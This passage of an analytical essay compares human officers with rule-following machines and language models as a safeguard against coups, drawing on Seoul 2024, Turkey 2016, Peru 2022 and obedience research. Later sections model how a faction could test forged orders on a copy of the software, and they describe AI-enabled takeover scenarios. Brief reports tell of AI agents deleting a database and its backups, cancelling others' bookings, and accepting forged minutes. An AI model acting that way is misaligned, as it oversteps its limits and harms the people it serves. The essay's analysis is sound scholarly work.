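An officer who isn't sure is therefore safer obeying, and a president can take advantage of that. Ghiotto imagines a president who loses an election, invokes the Insurrection Act, declares his opponent the cause of the insurgency and orders a special forces unit to kill him. A legal opinion gives the order what Ghiotto calls a gloss of legality. Officers are not trained to recognize that such an order is unlawful, and the military lawyers they would ask have limited authority and careers to protect. He concludes that the armed forces, which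 are supposed to be the last check on a coup, might lead one for the president. A manufactured trigger would make an unlawful order look lawful to a machine in roughly the same way.

Generals who take orders directly from the president risk dismissal more than prosecution if they refuse. Maurer (2024), in *Governing Military Norm-Defiance in a Norm-Defying Presidency*, points out that the main American offences of disobedience concern orders from members of the armed forces, and the president is a civilian. Convicting a general for refusing even a lawful presidential order would therefore be nearly impossible, but the president can dismiss him the same day and appoint somebody who will comply. Maurer adds that the law excuses refusal only when an order is illegal, so an officer who thinks an order lawful but immoral has no defence. In a later article, *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*,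 he proposes a limited statutory safe harbour for senior officers who defy orders to use force at home in violation of the public's constitutional rights.

South Korean courts are firmer about refusal. In the case of a student whom police tortured to death in 1987, the Supreme Court held that subordinates must not follow a superior's unlawful order. In April 2026 the Seoul High Court convicted former President Yoon Suk Yeol over false press guidance and held that officials need not carry out unlawful or unjust instructions, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*.

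### Seoul, 3 December 2024

At 10.28 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol went on television and declared South Korea's first martial law in 45 years. The constitution required him to lift it if a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members demanded it, so the outcome depended on whether 151 of them could reach the chamber and vote.

About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances, according to I-CONnect, the blog of a constitutional law journal, and some lawmakers climbed over the walls. At 11.25 p.m. Yoon made the army chief, General Park An-su, martial law commander, and a decree then banned all political activity. Park asked the national police chief to close the Assembly. After seeing the decree, the police shut out everyone, including lawmakers. They responded to a published document with the right name on it much as a machine would respond to a legal trigger.

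Yoon's martial law declaration had procedural defects. The Constitutional Court later found that the prime minister and the relevant ministers had not countersigned it and that Yoon had not notified the Assembly. Prosecutors also accused him of producing a document afterwards to cover for the missing countersignatures. There is little sign that anyone sent to the Assembly asked to see the countersignatures, a check that a machine could have been programmed to make.

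Special forces came by helicopter, later than planned. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled access to the restricted airspace over central Seoul, kept refusing them entry because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. He let them through after about 40 minutes, when army headquarters approved the flight. He objected on procedural grounds, so he did not have to judge whether the operation was constitutional.

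More than 200 soldiers entered the Assembly grounds around midnight. Soldiers from the 707th Special Missions Group, under Colonel Kim Hyun-tae, broke windows to enter the main building. Park You-soo, an Assembly security officer, grabbed two of them and held on until they all fell over. In The Korea Times' *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (2026), he says the soldiers were clearly both highly trained and holding back. They pushed forward to clear a path but did not threaten anyone with their weapons.

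According to the Constitutional Court's ruling, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), Yoon told the Special Warfare Command that there was no quorum yet and that it should "break down the doors and drag out the people inside". He also rang Lieutenant General Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defence Command, three times between 12.32 and 12.36 a.m. and suggested that four soldiers could carry out each lawmaker.

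Shortly after 1 a.m. the 190 lawmakers in the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. The soldiers inside told staff they had to wait for orders because nobody on their side had confirmed the result, but they left soon afterwards. Yoon lifted martial law at a cabinet meeting at 4.30 a.m.

When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it wrote that the Assembly could vote only because of "public resistance and the passive execution of duties by the military and police". A criminal court made a similar finding when it sentenced five commanders in September 2026 (최, 2026, *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년*). The judges gave Lee Jin-woo some credit for sending his men unarmed, and Park An-su for forbidding the special forces to use tasers and blank rounds. But they attributed the lack of violence by Lee's men mainly to passive field commanders and soldiers and to citizens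 who stood in the way.

### Refusal, delay and confusion

The courts' word "passive" covers several kinds of conduct. A soldier who refuses has decided not to carry out the order, whatever happens next. One who moves slowly may still carry it out, and one who is confused may do so energetically once somebody explains it. Reluctant soldiers fall in between, and their conduct probably depends on how hard their superiors push.

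Colonel Cho Sung-hyun is the best test case, because investigators have reconstructed his actions that night almost to the minute. Under Lee Jin-woo, he commanded a brigade-sized guard unit that included counter-terrorist troops. For months South Koreans knew him as the officer who told his men not to cross the Seogang Bridge, which leads to the Assembly. He received a medal in September 2025 and declined early promotion, and President Lee Jae Myung, Yoon's successor, called him a true soldier in March 2026, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *이 대통령 “조성현 대령, 특진 사양해 장군 진급 못 시켜···참군인, 기억해 주길*. On 19 August 2026 a special prosecutor indicted him for taking part in the insurrection.

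Hankyoreh 21's *조성현 대령의 그날, ‘공’과 ‘과’ 무엇이 앞서는가* (2026) gives the fullest account of the first half of Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's night. At 9.48 p.m. Lee Jin-woo told Cho to get ready to assemble troops, and at 10.05 to treat the call-up as a surprise exercise by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which was believable because inspectors had visited the week before. Cho saw Yoon's speech on his phone and still sent troops. At 0.42 a.m. Lee ordered him to go into the main building and drag the lawmakers out. Cho said yes, but called back about a minute later to ask Lee to reconsider and to suggest that Lee talk to the special forces commander first. He later told prosecutors that he did not know the law but had clearly felt he shouldn't do it.

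Lee then changed the order, telling Cho's men to open a path through the crowd while the special forces brought the lawmakers out. Cho passed this on to his 15 soldiers inside the grounds.

The second half of the night is more awkward for him. OhmyNews' *내란특검과 달라진 판단...종합특검이 밝힌 '조성현 진술'* reconstructs it from the judgment in Yoon's trial:

1. At 1.04 a.m., a minute after the vote by the court's timing, 51 more of Cho's soldiers reached the north end of the bridge. He told their commander that the task was to drag out everyone in the Assembly, and that they should leave their weapons and go in.
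2. At 1.20 the commander reported that traffic was holding them up on the way across. Cho told him that something was wrong, that they shouldn't enter the Assembly, and that they might clash with citizens. They turned back.
3. Between 1.30 and 1.40 Cho told Lee that the special forces were leaving and that he would leave too. Lee agreed.
4. At 1.47 he ordered all his troops back to barracks.

Two special prosecutors have drawn opposite conclusions from these facts. The first decided not to charge Cho, because he had finally refused an unlawful order and quickly undone the harm he had caused. By stopping his own reinforcements, he may also have discouraged the army from sending more special forces. The second thinks he cooperated until the plot was failing and then followed others in withdrawing. Investigators also have a recording in which he tells a caller, apparently Lee, that he will "continue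 the operation". Cho says this was an ordinary military sign-off (Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘서강대교 회군’ 조성현 대령, 특검 조사 출석…“‘작전하겠다’는 군대식 인사*), and that at 1.04 he was only describing the situation.

Cho's telephone call at 0.43 looks like genuine reluctance, since he made it 20 minutes before the vote, when nobody could know how the night would end. But he would hardly have passed on the altered order if he had refused outright. The reversal at 1.20 came after the vote, when obeying had become much riskier. Traffic also accounted for part of what the public later credited to his conscience.

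Confusion helped the plotters at first. Cho knew the alert level was normal and had sent part of his force to train in Gangwon province, so he had good reason to doubt that there was an emergency. But the story about an exercise gave him an innocent reason to move his troops anyway.

### Turkey, July 2016

On the evening of 15 July 2016, a group of Turkish officers sent martial-law orders to units across the country over the armed forces' message system. The orders came from a "Peace at Home Council", which had no legal existence, and named martial-law commanders for the provinces. The plotters had already seized General Hulusi Akar, the chief of the general staff, with the help of his aide. They tried to get him to endorse the takeover, but he refused.

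Many of the conscripts and cadets the plotters sent into the streets later said their officers had told them they were on an exercise or responding to a terrorist attack. Some learned the truth from civilians who climbed onto the tanks and argued with them. Turkish courts still sentenced a number of cadets to life in prison.

General Ümit Dündar, who commanded the First Army in Istanbul, said on television that the plotters were a small group acting outside the chain of command. Other senior officers phoned news channels to say the same. Shortly after midnight, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on CNN Türk by video call and asked people to go out into the streets. A rebel general arrived at the special forces' headquarters in Ankara to take command. The lawful commander had phoned a sergeant, Ömer Halisdemir, and ordered him to stop the general. Halisdemir shot the general dead, and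 the general's escort killed Halisdemir.

About 250 people died, not counting the plotters. Most of the army did not join, but it is hard to tell how many commanders were loyal and how many were waiting to see who would win.

The orders came over the proper military network, but the denials that undid them came over commercial television and private telephones. An officer could see that an unknown council had signed the orders and that a general he knew was on the news denouncing them. A rule-bound force that listened only to authenticated channels, as good security practice suggests, would have ignored the denials. It might also have ignored the orders, if the council had no key to authenticate them. But Akar's aide was in the plot, and anyone that close to a commander may have access to his credential.

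The Turkish generals mostly defended a chain of command, so they did not need to interpret the constitution. That made their decision easier than the one officers faced in Seoul, where the orders came down the chain from the lawful president.

### Peru, December 2022

President Pedro Castillo of Peru was due to face an impeachment vote on 7 December 2022. Shortly before noon he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, would rule by decree, and would reorganise the courts and the prosecution service. He also declared a night-time curfew. Article 134 of the constitution lets a president dissolve Congress only if it has voted down two cabinets, and this Congress had not done so.

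Within about two hours, the joint command of the armed forces and the national police issued a short statement citing Article 134 and announcing that they would not comply with any act that violated the constitutional order. Congress then removed Castillo by 101 votes to 6, and his bodyguards drove him to a police station. In November 2025 Peru's Supreme Court sentenced him to 11 years and five months for conspiracy to commit rebellion.

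This is the clearest refusal of the three cases. The commanders acted together, in public and before any soldier had moved, and gave a legal reason that anyone could check. The condition in Article 134 was also close to a fixed rule, since it depended on whether two cabinets had fallen. A machine with an accurate record of congressional votes could have reached the same answer.

Refusal was also easy because Castillo was unpopular, several of his ministers resigned within the hour, and the army's commander had left his post that same day, so the president had little control over the army he was relying on. When President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress on 5 April 1992, in breach of the same kind of rule, the joint command backed him and tanks went out into Lima. Fujimori was popular and had prepared the generals. The legal defect was much the same in both years, so the constitutional text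 cannot explain why the armed forces acted differently.

Although the commanders respected the constitution, soldiers and police killed dozens of people in the protests after Castillo's removal.

### What soldiers say they would do

Between 13 and 30 June 2025, while National Guard soldiers and Marines were deployed in Los Angeles, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops about unlawful orders. Eighty per cent recognised that they must sometimes refuse orders, according to *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025), an Air Force Times article by members of the team. Another 9 per cent said they would obey any order, 9 per cent did not know and 2 per cent would not comment. Asked for examples of orders they would disobey, 26 per cent of the troops wrote about harming civilians.

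Their answers about particular orders were less reassuring. Between a third and a half said they would disobey an order to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. Of those who were asked the nuclear question first, 69 per cent said they would obey, compared with 56 per cent of those who had first answered questions about the duty to refuse unlawful orders. A reminder that shooting civilians breaks international law raised the share willing to refuse by 8 percentage points.

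The order of the questions changed the results by 13 points, which suggests that many troops had no settled answer. It also suggests that a short reminder at the right moment might change what some of them do, though the survey could measure only what they wrote. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Charli Carpenter, who directs the laboratory behind the survey, says that whether troops would really disobey is a "murkier question".

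None of the orders the team describes involved closing a legislature or surrounding a court. Bombing a city is about as manifestly unlawful as an order can be. If more than half would obey that, an order against a legislature or court that comes with a president's signature and a lawyer's memorandum should meet even less resistance. The exception would be if soldiers are more protective of their own parliament than of a foreign city, as the soldiers in Seoul perhaps were.

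Experiments suggest that people are poor at predicting whether they would disobey an order. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues published a study in which an unknown "Dr Smith" telephoned nurses on hospital wards and told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug. The label gave 10 as the maximum dose, hospital policy forbade orders by telephone, and nobody had authorised the drug for use. Of 22 nurses, 21 went to give it before an observer stopped them. When the team described the same situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, 31 said they would not have complied.

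Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange found a similar gap between expected and actual obedience in Amsterdam in 2012. An experimenter asked students to write to their friends recommending a study that was plainly harmful. When the researchers described the request to 138 students, fewer than 4 per cent expected to obey. Of the 149 who were actually asked, about 77 per cent obeyed.

Survey answers are weak evidence of how many soldiers will refuse an order, and they probably overstate the number. They are better evidence of which orders trouble soldiers most and what information might sway them. The surveys had no questions about deliberately slow compliance, so they don't measure it.

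### Milgram and his critics

The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known obedience experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962. Each participant, acting as a teacher, was told to give a learner a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer, from 15 volts up to 450. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. Whenever the participant hesitated, a man in a grey laboratory coat told him to go on. In the first published version, 26 of 40 men continued to 450 volts.

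Milgram also varied the setting, which changed the results a great deal. The comparison with a coup in the table's last column is loose, because none of his participants was a soldier under orders.

| What Milgram changed | Went to 450 volts | Nearest counterpart in a coup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | A superior on the spot gives the order |
| The experimenter gave orders by telephone | About 20% | Headquarters is far away |
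| Two other "teachers" refused | 10% | Neighbouring units refuse |
| Two experimenters disagreed | None | Two people claim command |
| Somebody else pressed the switch | About 93% | Drivers, pilots and signals staff |

In the version of Milgram's obedience experiment where the orders came by telephone, some of the men gave weaker shocks than they reported. Yoon's calls to General Lee were somewhat similar, since those orders also came from a distance. An officer who answers obediently on the phone and then does little is also behaving somewhat like these men.

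Critics have weakened Milgram's findings but have not refuted them. Gina Perry searched the Yale archive and found that the experimenter often left his script and pressed people much harder than Milgram had reported. In 2020 she and her colleagues reported that, in Milgram's own follow-up data, participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. For ethical reasons, Jerry Burger's partial replication of 2009 ended at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out. At that point 70 per cent were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's comparable version. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues reported in 2017 that 72 of 80 participants pressed all ten buttons in a shorter series of shocks.

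Burger also noticed that participants mostly gave in to appeals to the experiment's needs, but refused when the experimenter told them they had no other choice. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam think this shows that people go along because they identify with the person in charge and his purpose, and that they resist a bare command. If they are right, a faction does better to persuade soldiers that they are saving the country than to order them to act. Most coup proclamations try to persuade soldiers of this.

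Hofling's result also depended on its setting. The nurses in the 1966 study were alone with an unfamiliar drug. When Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the study in 1977 with Valium, which nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues as they normally would, only 2 of 18 complied.

### How officers checked and decided

Outside the laboratory, too, officers who could consult someone other than the person giving the order did better than those who could not. In 1944, for example, Major Remer spoke to Hitler by telephone and learned that he was still alive. At Köpenick, soldiers obeyed an impostor in a captain's uniform without questioning him.

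Military lawyers were useful in one part of the Seoul plot. The Defence Counterintelligence Command sent teams to take servers from the National Election Commission. Jeong Seong-woo, a senior officer in the command, asked its lawyers about the mission, and they objected strongly. He told the teams to keep their distance, and some of them spent the time at a convenience store. Soldiers from the separate Defence Intelligence Command did enter the commission's offices, where they took the night staff's telephones and recorded the computer systems.

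When prosecutors indicted Colonel Cho, they also charged two senior lawyers. They accused the defence ministry's top legal officer of neglecting his duty by not giving the minister the advice the situation called for, and the army's chief lawyer of going along with the insurrection by boarding a bus bound for martial law headquarters after the Assembly had voted (Segye Ilbo's *서강대교 넘지마라” 조성현 대령 결국 재판행…내란 혐의*). If the charges hold up, Ghiotto's worry about lawyers' careers fits these two better than it fits the lawyers Jeong consulted.

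News reached everybody in all three countries, with mixed results. In Turkey, soldiers learned from it that their orders were false. In Seoul, Cho learned what Yoon was complaining about, mostly the opposition's conduct in parliament. The second special prosecutor says that any citizen could see from this that the president was abusing his power, but Cho sent the troops anyway. The news did not contradict the order, since the president really had declared martial law, and Cho would have had to judge for himself that the reasons were inadequate.

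Waiting to see what others do may have been the most common way of deciding, though it is the least admirable. Cho told Lee that he was leaving because the special forces were leaving. Soldiers who wait can end up on either side, since a few early successes for the plotters would have given hesitant officers a reason to join. The criminologist Eva Whitehead, whose research the Massachusetts team cites, found that refusal encourages others to refuse and works best when it is public. Peru's joint command refused in a public statement, but the officers in Seoul who disliked their orders mostly kept it to themselves, so each had little way of knowing how many felt the same.

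Fear of a later trial is hard to separate from conscience, because officers give both reasons afterwards. Three days after martial law, Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, said in an online interview that he had not passed on the order to drag lawmakers out because it was plainly illegal and his men would later have to answer for it. South Korean officers had a precedent to consider, since courts had convicted two former presidents, Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo, in 1996 over their seizure of power in 1979 and 1980. But the court that sentenced Kwak in September 2026 found that he had taken the leading part in sending troops to stop the vote. It gave him nine years, the shortest of the five sentences, largely because he had cooperated with investigators from the start.

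The threat of trial also depends on who will run the courts, and an officer who expects the plot to succeed has to fear the plotters' courts instead. South Korea has since made compliance look much more dangerous. Besides the five senior commanders, its courts have convicted lower-ranking officers who led the troops or helped direct them. Kim Hyun-tae received 12 years in prison, and two brigadier generals received 10 and five (The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026)). The Constitutional Court also removed the national police chief, who had "actively disrupted" the Assembly (Associated Press' *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025)). Cho's indictment is less helpful because it shows that an officer who turns back halfway may still face trial. That could persuade the next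 officer to refuse at the outset, or to carry on.

None of these checks works on commanders who have decided to take part. The court found that Yeo In-hyung, the head of counterintelligence, had met Yoon and the defence minister repeatedly before the declaration. He had written notes listing 14 people to arrest, places to hold them and the election servers to seize, and much of what happened matched the notes. The day before the declaration, Lee Jin-woo had written down a plan to seal the Assembly with counter-terrorist troops. Moon Sang-ho, of the Defence Intelligence Command, had helped plan the detention of election officials, although his organisation had no power to investigate them. Yeo was sentenced to 18 years in prison, Lee to 15 and Moon to 12. Yoon had the power to appoint all three, and they controlled the units he needed. Most of the soldiers who went to the Assembly learned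 their mission only after they had set out.

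## Fixed rules and human judgement compared

Reluctant soldiers in Seoul helped give lawmakers time to vote. A rule-bound force would not hesitate as they did, but it would also lack the ambition and fear that have drawn officers into coups. Fixed rules are probably a weaker defence than human officers against someone who holds office or controls a court and has months to prepare, but probably a stronger one against a popular general, or anyone who can bribe officers, frighten them or convince them that he has already won.

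### Rules and standards

Rules and standards differ mainly in when their content is decided, as Kaplow (1992) explains in *Rules Versus Standards*. A legislature decides the content of a rule before anyone acts, for example by setting a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour. With a standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed", a court decides afterwards whether a particular driver went too fast. Rules usually take more effort to write because somebody has to think through the cases in advance, but less effort to apply because drivers and judges don't have to work out each time what is reasonable. Rules therefore suit conduct that happens often and in much the same form. Orders to deploy an army at home are rare, and the crises behind them vary widely, so a standard looks better for them if effort is the only consideration.

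Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to obey the law when they can easily find out what it requires. That helps a faction as much as an honest official, because the faction can plan around a rule. Under a standard, the faction has to act before it learns how an officer or a judge will interpret the law.

Tax law has the same problem. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to take some shares out of a company she owned without paying the tax on a dividend. The law exempted corporate reorganisations, so she set up a new company, moved the shares into it and dissolved it a few days later, keeping the shares. Each step matched the words of the statute. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) the Supreme Court still made her pay because the new company had no business purpose. The judges could consider the purpose of the transaction as well as its form, but they ruled more than six years after it took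 place.

Writing a longer rule would help less than it might seem. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have clear cases and doubtful ones, which he called their "open texture". A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers an electric toy car. Lon Fuller, answering an earlier version of the example in 1958, asked about a working army truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, yet the ban was hardly meant for it. In the specimen rule, "competent court" has doubtful cases like Hart's toy car. A proclamation that cites a staged riot is closer to Fuller's truck, because it fits the rule's wording but not its purpose.

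Hart also discussed games in which the scorer's decision is final. Players can still say that the scorer made a mistake, because the scoring rule exists apart from him. If he ignores the rule often enough, they are playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". A force that obeys every ruling of the highest court would be playing scorer's discretion from the start. Human officers can at least notice when a court stops applying the law, although the officers in Venezuela in 2017 kept obeying.

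### Twenty units

Suppose that a faction needs 15 of a country's 20 units to take the capital, and that each unit accepts a false order with probability *p*. If the units decide independently, the faction's chance of success is the chance that at least 15 accept:

P = Σ C(20, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*), summed from *k* = 15 to 20

If all 20 run the same model and make the same decision, the chance is *p*. The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

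| Chance that one unit accepts | At least 15 of 20 accept, deciding independently | At least 15 of 20 accept, deciding alike |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Under 0.01% | 30% |
| 60% | 13% | 60% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% |

Independent decisions protect the country very well against an order that most units doubt, but leave it slightly worse off against one that fools nearly all of them. The two columns cross where each unit has just under an 80 per cent chance of accepting the order. Independent units will still back a lawful government if they can tell real orders from false ones reasonably well. Suppose each unit accepts a genuine order 90 per cent of the time and a false one 60 per cent of the time. If 15 units are needed, a lawful president gets them 99 per cent of the time and a plotter gets them 13 per cent of the time. If the units share a single decision, the figures are 90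 and 60 per cent.

A failed coup would look different in the two armies. At 60 per cent, units that decide independently would typically split about 12 to 8, and the two sides might start shooting at each other. Units that decide alike would all obey or all stay put.

Economists use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021 and showed that a scoring rule can look best to each person who adopts it and still leave everyone worse off, because they all make the same errors (*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the result). The evidence so far on how closely copies of a language model agree comes from forecasting. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often agents running the same model got the same questions wrong. The correlation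 between their errors averaged about 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for one family of models to 0.83 for another. Ten such agents were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their joint market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2 per cent of the time.

More copies would barely help. The standard formula for the effective number of independent judges is *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation. With *ρ* at 0.68, a thousand copies are equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. To apply the same figure to the 20-unit model, suppose the units follow a shared decision 68 per cent of the time and decide separately otherwise. At 60 per cent acceptance, the faction then succeeds about 45 per cent of the time, much nearer to the shared case than to the independent one. Forecasting is very different from deciding whether to obey an order,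 so this figure is only a rough guess at the size of the effect.

Models from different companies may not be independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, although the models had probably seen the answers to some questions in training. Part of this agreement is harmless. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can agree often just because both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, so the amount of excess agreement measured depends on how often one expects independent models to agree. A very good forgery would likewise fool separate human officers.

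Officers do not decide independently, because they attend the same academies, hear the same news and watch what neighbouring units do. When Peru's joint command backed Fujimori in 1992, a few generals determined what most of the army did. A human army therefore falls somewhere between the two columns, and a very hierarchical one may be close to the right-hand column.

The number of units the faction needs matters as much as the correlation between their decisions. If five of the 20 are enough because the others will stay in barracks, independence helps the faction. When each unit has a 30 per cent chance of accepting, at least five independent units accept about 76 per cent of the time, against 30 per cent for units that decide alike. A plotter who needs only a few battalions can look for willing commanders, and a varied officer corps is likely to contain some. The argument from independence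 therefore holds only if the rest of the army would intervene.

### Rehearsal on a copy

A faction with a copy of the force's software could test false papers on it in private. If each package of papers had an independent 2 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 would pass is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. If the faction instead had to send its packages to the real force one at a time, the force would probably refuse the first, and the refusal might alert somebody.

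The figure assumes that attempts are independent, which could make it too high or too low. Similar packages would tend to fail for the same reason, which lowers the figure. But a faction would learn from each refusal and make better attempts later, which raises it. A package that passes on the copy might still fail on the real force, which would have live sensors and a current register of office-holders. If it did pass there, it would probably pass in most units, because they run the same software.

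Rehearsal matters more for software that weighs evidence than for plain checklists, because nobody can tell from such software's instructions what evidence it will accept. Rehearsal would also be easiest for the people whom the specimen rule restrains least. An outsider would have to steal a copy of the software, but a defence ministry would own many copies and could test them in a hundred imaginary emergencies, describing the tests as training.

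When coup plotters sound out an officer, he may report them. On the afternoon of 15 July 2016, a Turkish army major warned the national intelligence agency of a plan to seize its chief. By most accounts, the plotters then moved their coup forward from the early hours of the next morning to that evening, when the streets were still full. Plotters also can't make an officer forget the approach and try again with a better argument. Even his first answer is a poor guide to what he would do, because people are bad at predicting their own obedience.

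Keeping the conditions secret would slow down an outsider, and a faction that doesn't know which registers the force consults has to falsify more of them. But many people would have to know the conditions, including the ministers, lawyers, programmers and auditors who wrote and tested them, and secrecy does nothing against a president who can ask to read them. Most of the substance would be public anyway, because the constitution states who commands the army and who may declare an emergency. Secrecy also keeps honest outsiders from finding mistakes. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key, and cryptographers have long followed this principle.

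### The case for rules over officers

A machine that follows fixed rules cannot be bribed, threatened or won over with an offer of political office. It has no regimental, regional or religious ties to plotters, and no ambition to rule. Since most coups have come from within the armed forces, a state that replaced its officers with machines would remove many of the people most likely to seize power, as well as the people who might stop them.

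A rule also treats a popular general like an unpopular one. When Napoleon returned from exile on Elba in 1815 with about a thousand men, the regiments that King Louis XVIII sent to arrest him joined him one after another. Louis was the lawful king and Napoleon had abdicated, so a rule-bound force with an accurate register would have arrested Napoleon. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that one purpose of rules is to keep decisions away from people whom the rule-makers don't trust to make them. Judging by Pakistan's record, its citizens would have had good reason to keep its generals from deciding who governs.

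Rules also remove much of the advantage of looking like the winner. Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for *Seizing Power* (2014), describes a coup as a coordination game in which officers mostly want to end up on the same side as everyone else. This is why plotters rush to the radio station to declare victory. A force whose rules disregard broadcasts and who is winning can't be drawn in that way, so a faction without a valid order would gain nothing from such a declaration. If everyone knew this, some plotters would presumably not try.

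Finally, the predictability that lets a faction rehearse also lets designers test the rules. They can run a rule against every coup in the historical record, correct what fails, and expect the same behaviour next time. An army cannot test its colonels this way, and exercises reveal little about what they would do in a real coup.

These advantages would help little against a lawful incumbent such as Marcos. Somebody also has to decide how strict the rule is. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, a Journal of Democracy article about surveillance, notes that any predictive system needs a threshold, and that lowering it produces false alarms while raising it misses real threats. Its main example is China, which has swung between tightening and abruptly loosening. A rule for obeying orders involves the same trade-off. If the force refused a genuine order during a deadly flood, the government would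 be under great pressure to loosen the rule, and the change would reach every unit at once, whereas an officer who learned the wrong lesson from the flood would affect only his own battalion.

### The people behind the machines

Subordinates who are capable of running a state well can also overthrow its ruler, so many dictators have preferred loyal mediocrities. Seva Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *The AI Autocrat*, doubt that AI would free a ruler from this problem, although he can use it to watch his subordinates more closely or to replace them. AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and the ruler cannot judge the engineers' work himself. He would come to depend on a smaller and less visible group, whom Gunitsky and Schneier compare to the Praetorian Guard, the bodyguards who installed and overthrew Roman emperors. Engineers who had struck a deal with a rival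 could delay a warning for a few hours without anyone in the palace noticing.

If they are right, human judgement would survive in a rule-bound force, but it would move to the people who maintain the register of office-holders, the keys and the software. It would be a weaker safeguard there. A soldier ordered to clear a parliament can see what he is being asked to do, while a technician who updates a list of judges may not know that the change decides whom the army obeys. There would also be far fewer technicians than soldiers, so a faction would have fewer people to win over, and fewer people might warn a lawful government.

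Scenarios in Forethought's study suggest that even this dependence may not last. In one, the head of a leading AI company replaces his senior engineers with AI systems that follow any legal instruction, and in another, systems loyal to him build the next generation to be loyal too, which would leave nobody to refuse. Gunitsky and Schneier expect AI to need human maintainers for the foreseeable future, so the disagreement is mostly about how soon AI can maintain itself. Until then, a ruler who rents his systems from abroad also depends on foreigners. In June 2026, according to another essay by Schneier, the American government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable model, and the company shut it off for everyone because it could not tell who was foreign.

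Several writers defend the human check that automation would weaken. TPM's *Anthropic's Fight With the Pentagon* argues that democracies are resilient because they spread responsibility over many people in independent roles, including officers who can refuse unlawful orders, and a faction would find it hard to compromise them all. This argument matches the left-hand side of the 20-unit model and has the same limits. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, notes that an autocrat still needs henchmen to act on surveillance, and they can shirk, defect or disobey.

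Technology may weaken the human check even where soldiers are not replaced. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, warns that autocrats could use AI to find officials who slow-walk, leak and refuse to cooperate. They could use it to find disobedient officers too. In Seoul a commander could report that traffic was holding up his men on a bridge, but a general with a live map of every vehicle would know whether that was true. A rule-bound force should therefore be compared with officers who are watched much more closely than those of 1944 or 2024 and would probably find quiet disobedience harder.

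China shows why a ruler might want AI in place of human commanders. In January 2026 its defence ministry put two of the military's most senior commanders under investigation, and five of the six men whom Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are now gone. War on the Rocks' *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* interprets the purges and the army's enthusiasm for AI as two responses to the same distrust of human commanders. In 2025 the army's newspaper published 153 articles insisting that a human commander has the final decision, up from 45 in 2018, but its coverage of AI grew almost as fast, so the emphasis has changed less than those counts suggest. The essay does not claim that China has given machines command of troops.

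### Where language models fit

Language models seem to fall between a checklist and a human officer. A model can read a constitution, compare a proclamation with it and reason about the purpose of an emergency power. In the experiments with AI judges, GPT-4o and GPT-5 followed the legal materials more closely than federal judges did. But language models seem to have some of the weaknesses of both checklists and officers at full strength, rather than in a milder form.

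Like fixed rules, AI agents can follow instructions too literally. Barath Raghavan and Schneier compare them to the genies of folklore, who grant a wish in a way that the wisher never wanted. One agent completed a routine task but deleted a company's database and all its backups while trying to get past a snag. Another got somebody into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Raghavan and Schneier want developers to measure how far an AI system's behaviour departs from what people meant, which they call a "Genie coefficient". A checklist like Beanstalk's can also produce a bad result by following its terms, but it can take only the actions that its programmers wrote. An agent can find new ones, so a model given a valid order to secure a building might carry it out in ways that the person who wrote the order never considered.

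Arguments can sway language models and people, but not a checklist. Seymour Cash, the vending machine's supervising agent, first rejected the forged minutes and then persuaded itself to accept them. In Basta and colleagues' tests, citations swayed several models that could not look up the sources.

| Weakness | Fixed checklist | Language model | Officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faction can learn beforehand what will work | Yes, by reading it | Largely, by testing a copy | Only by sounding people out, at some risk |
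| Units make the same mistake together | Yes | Mostly | Partly, through shared commanders and news |
| Follows the wording against the purpose | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
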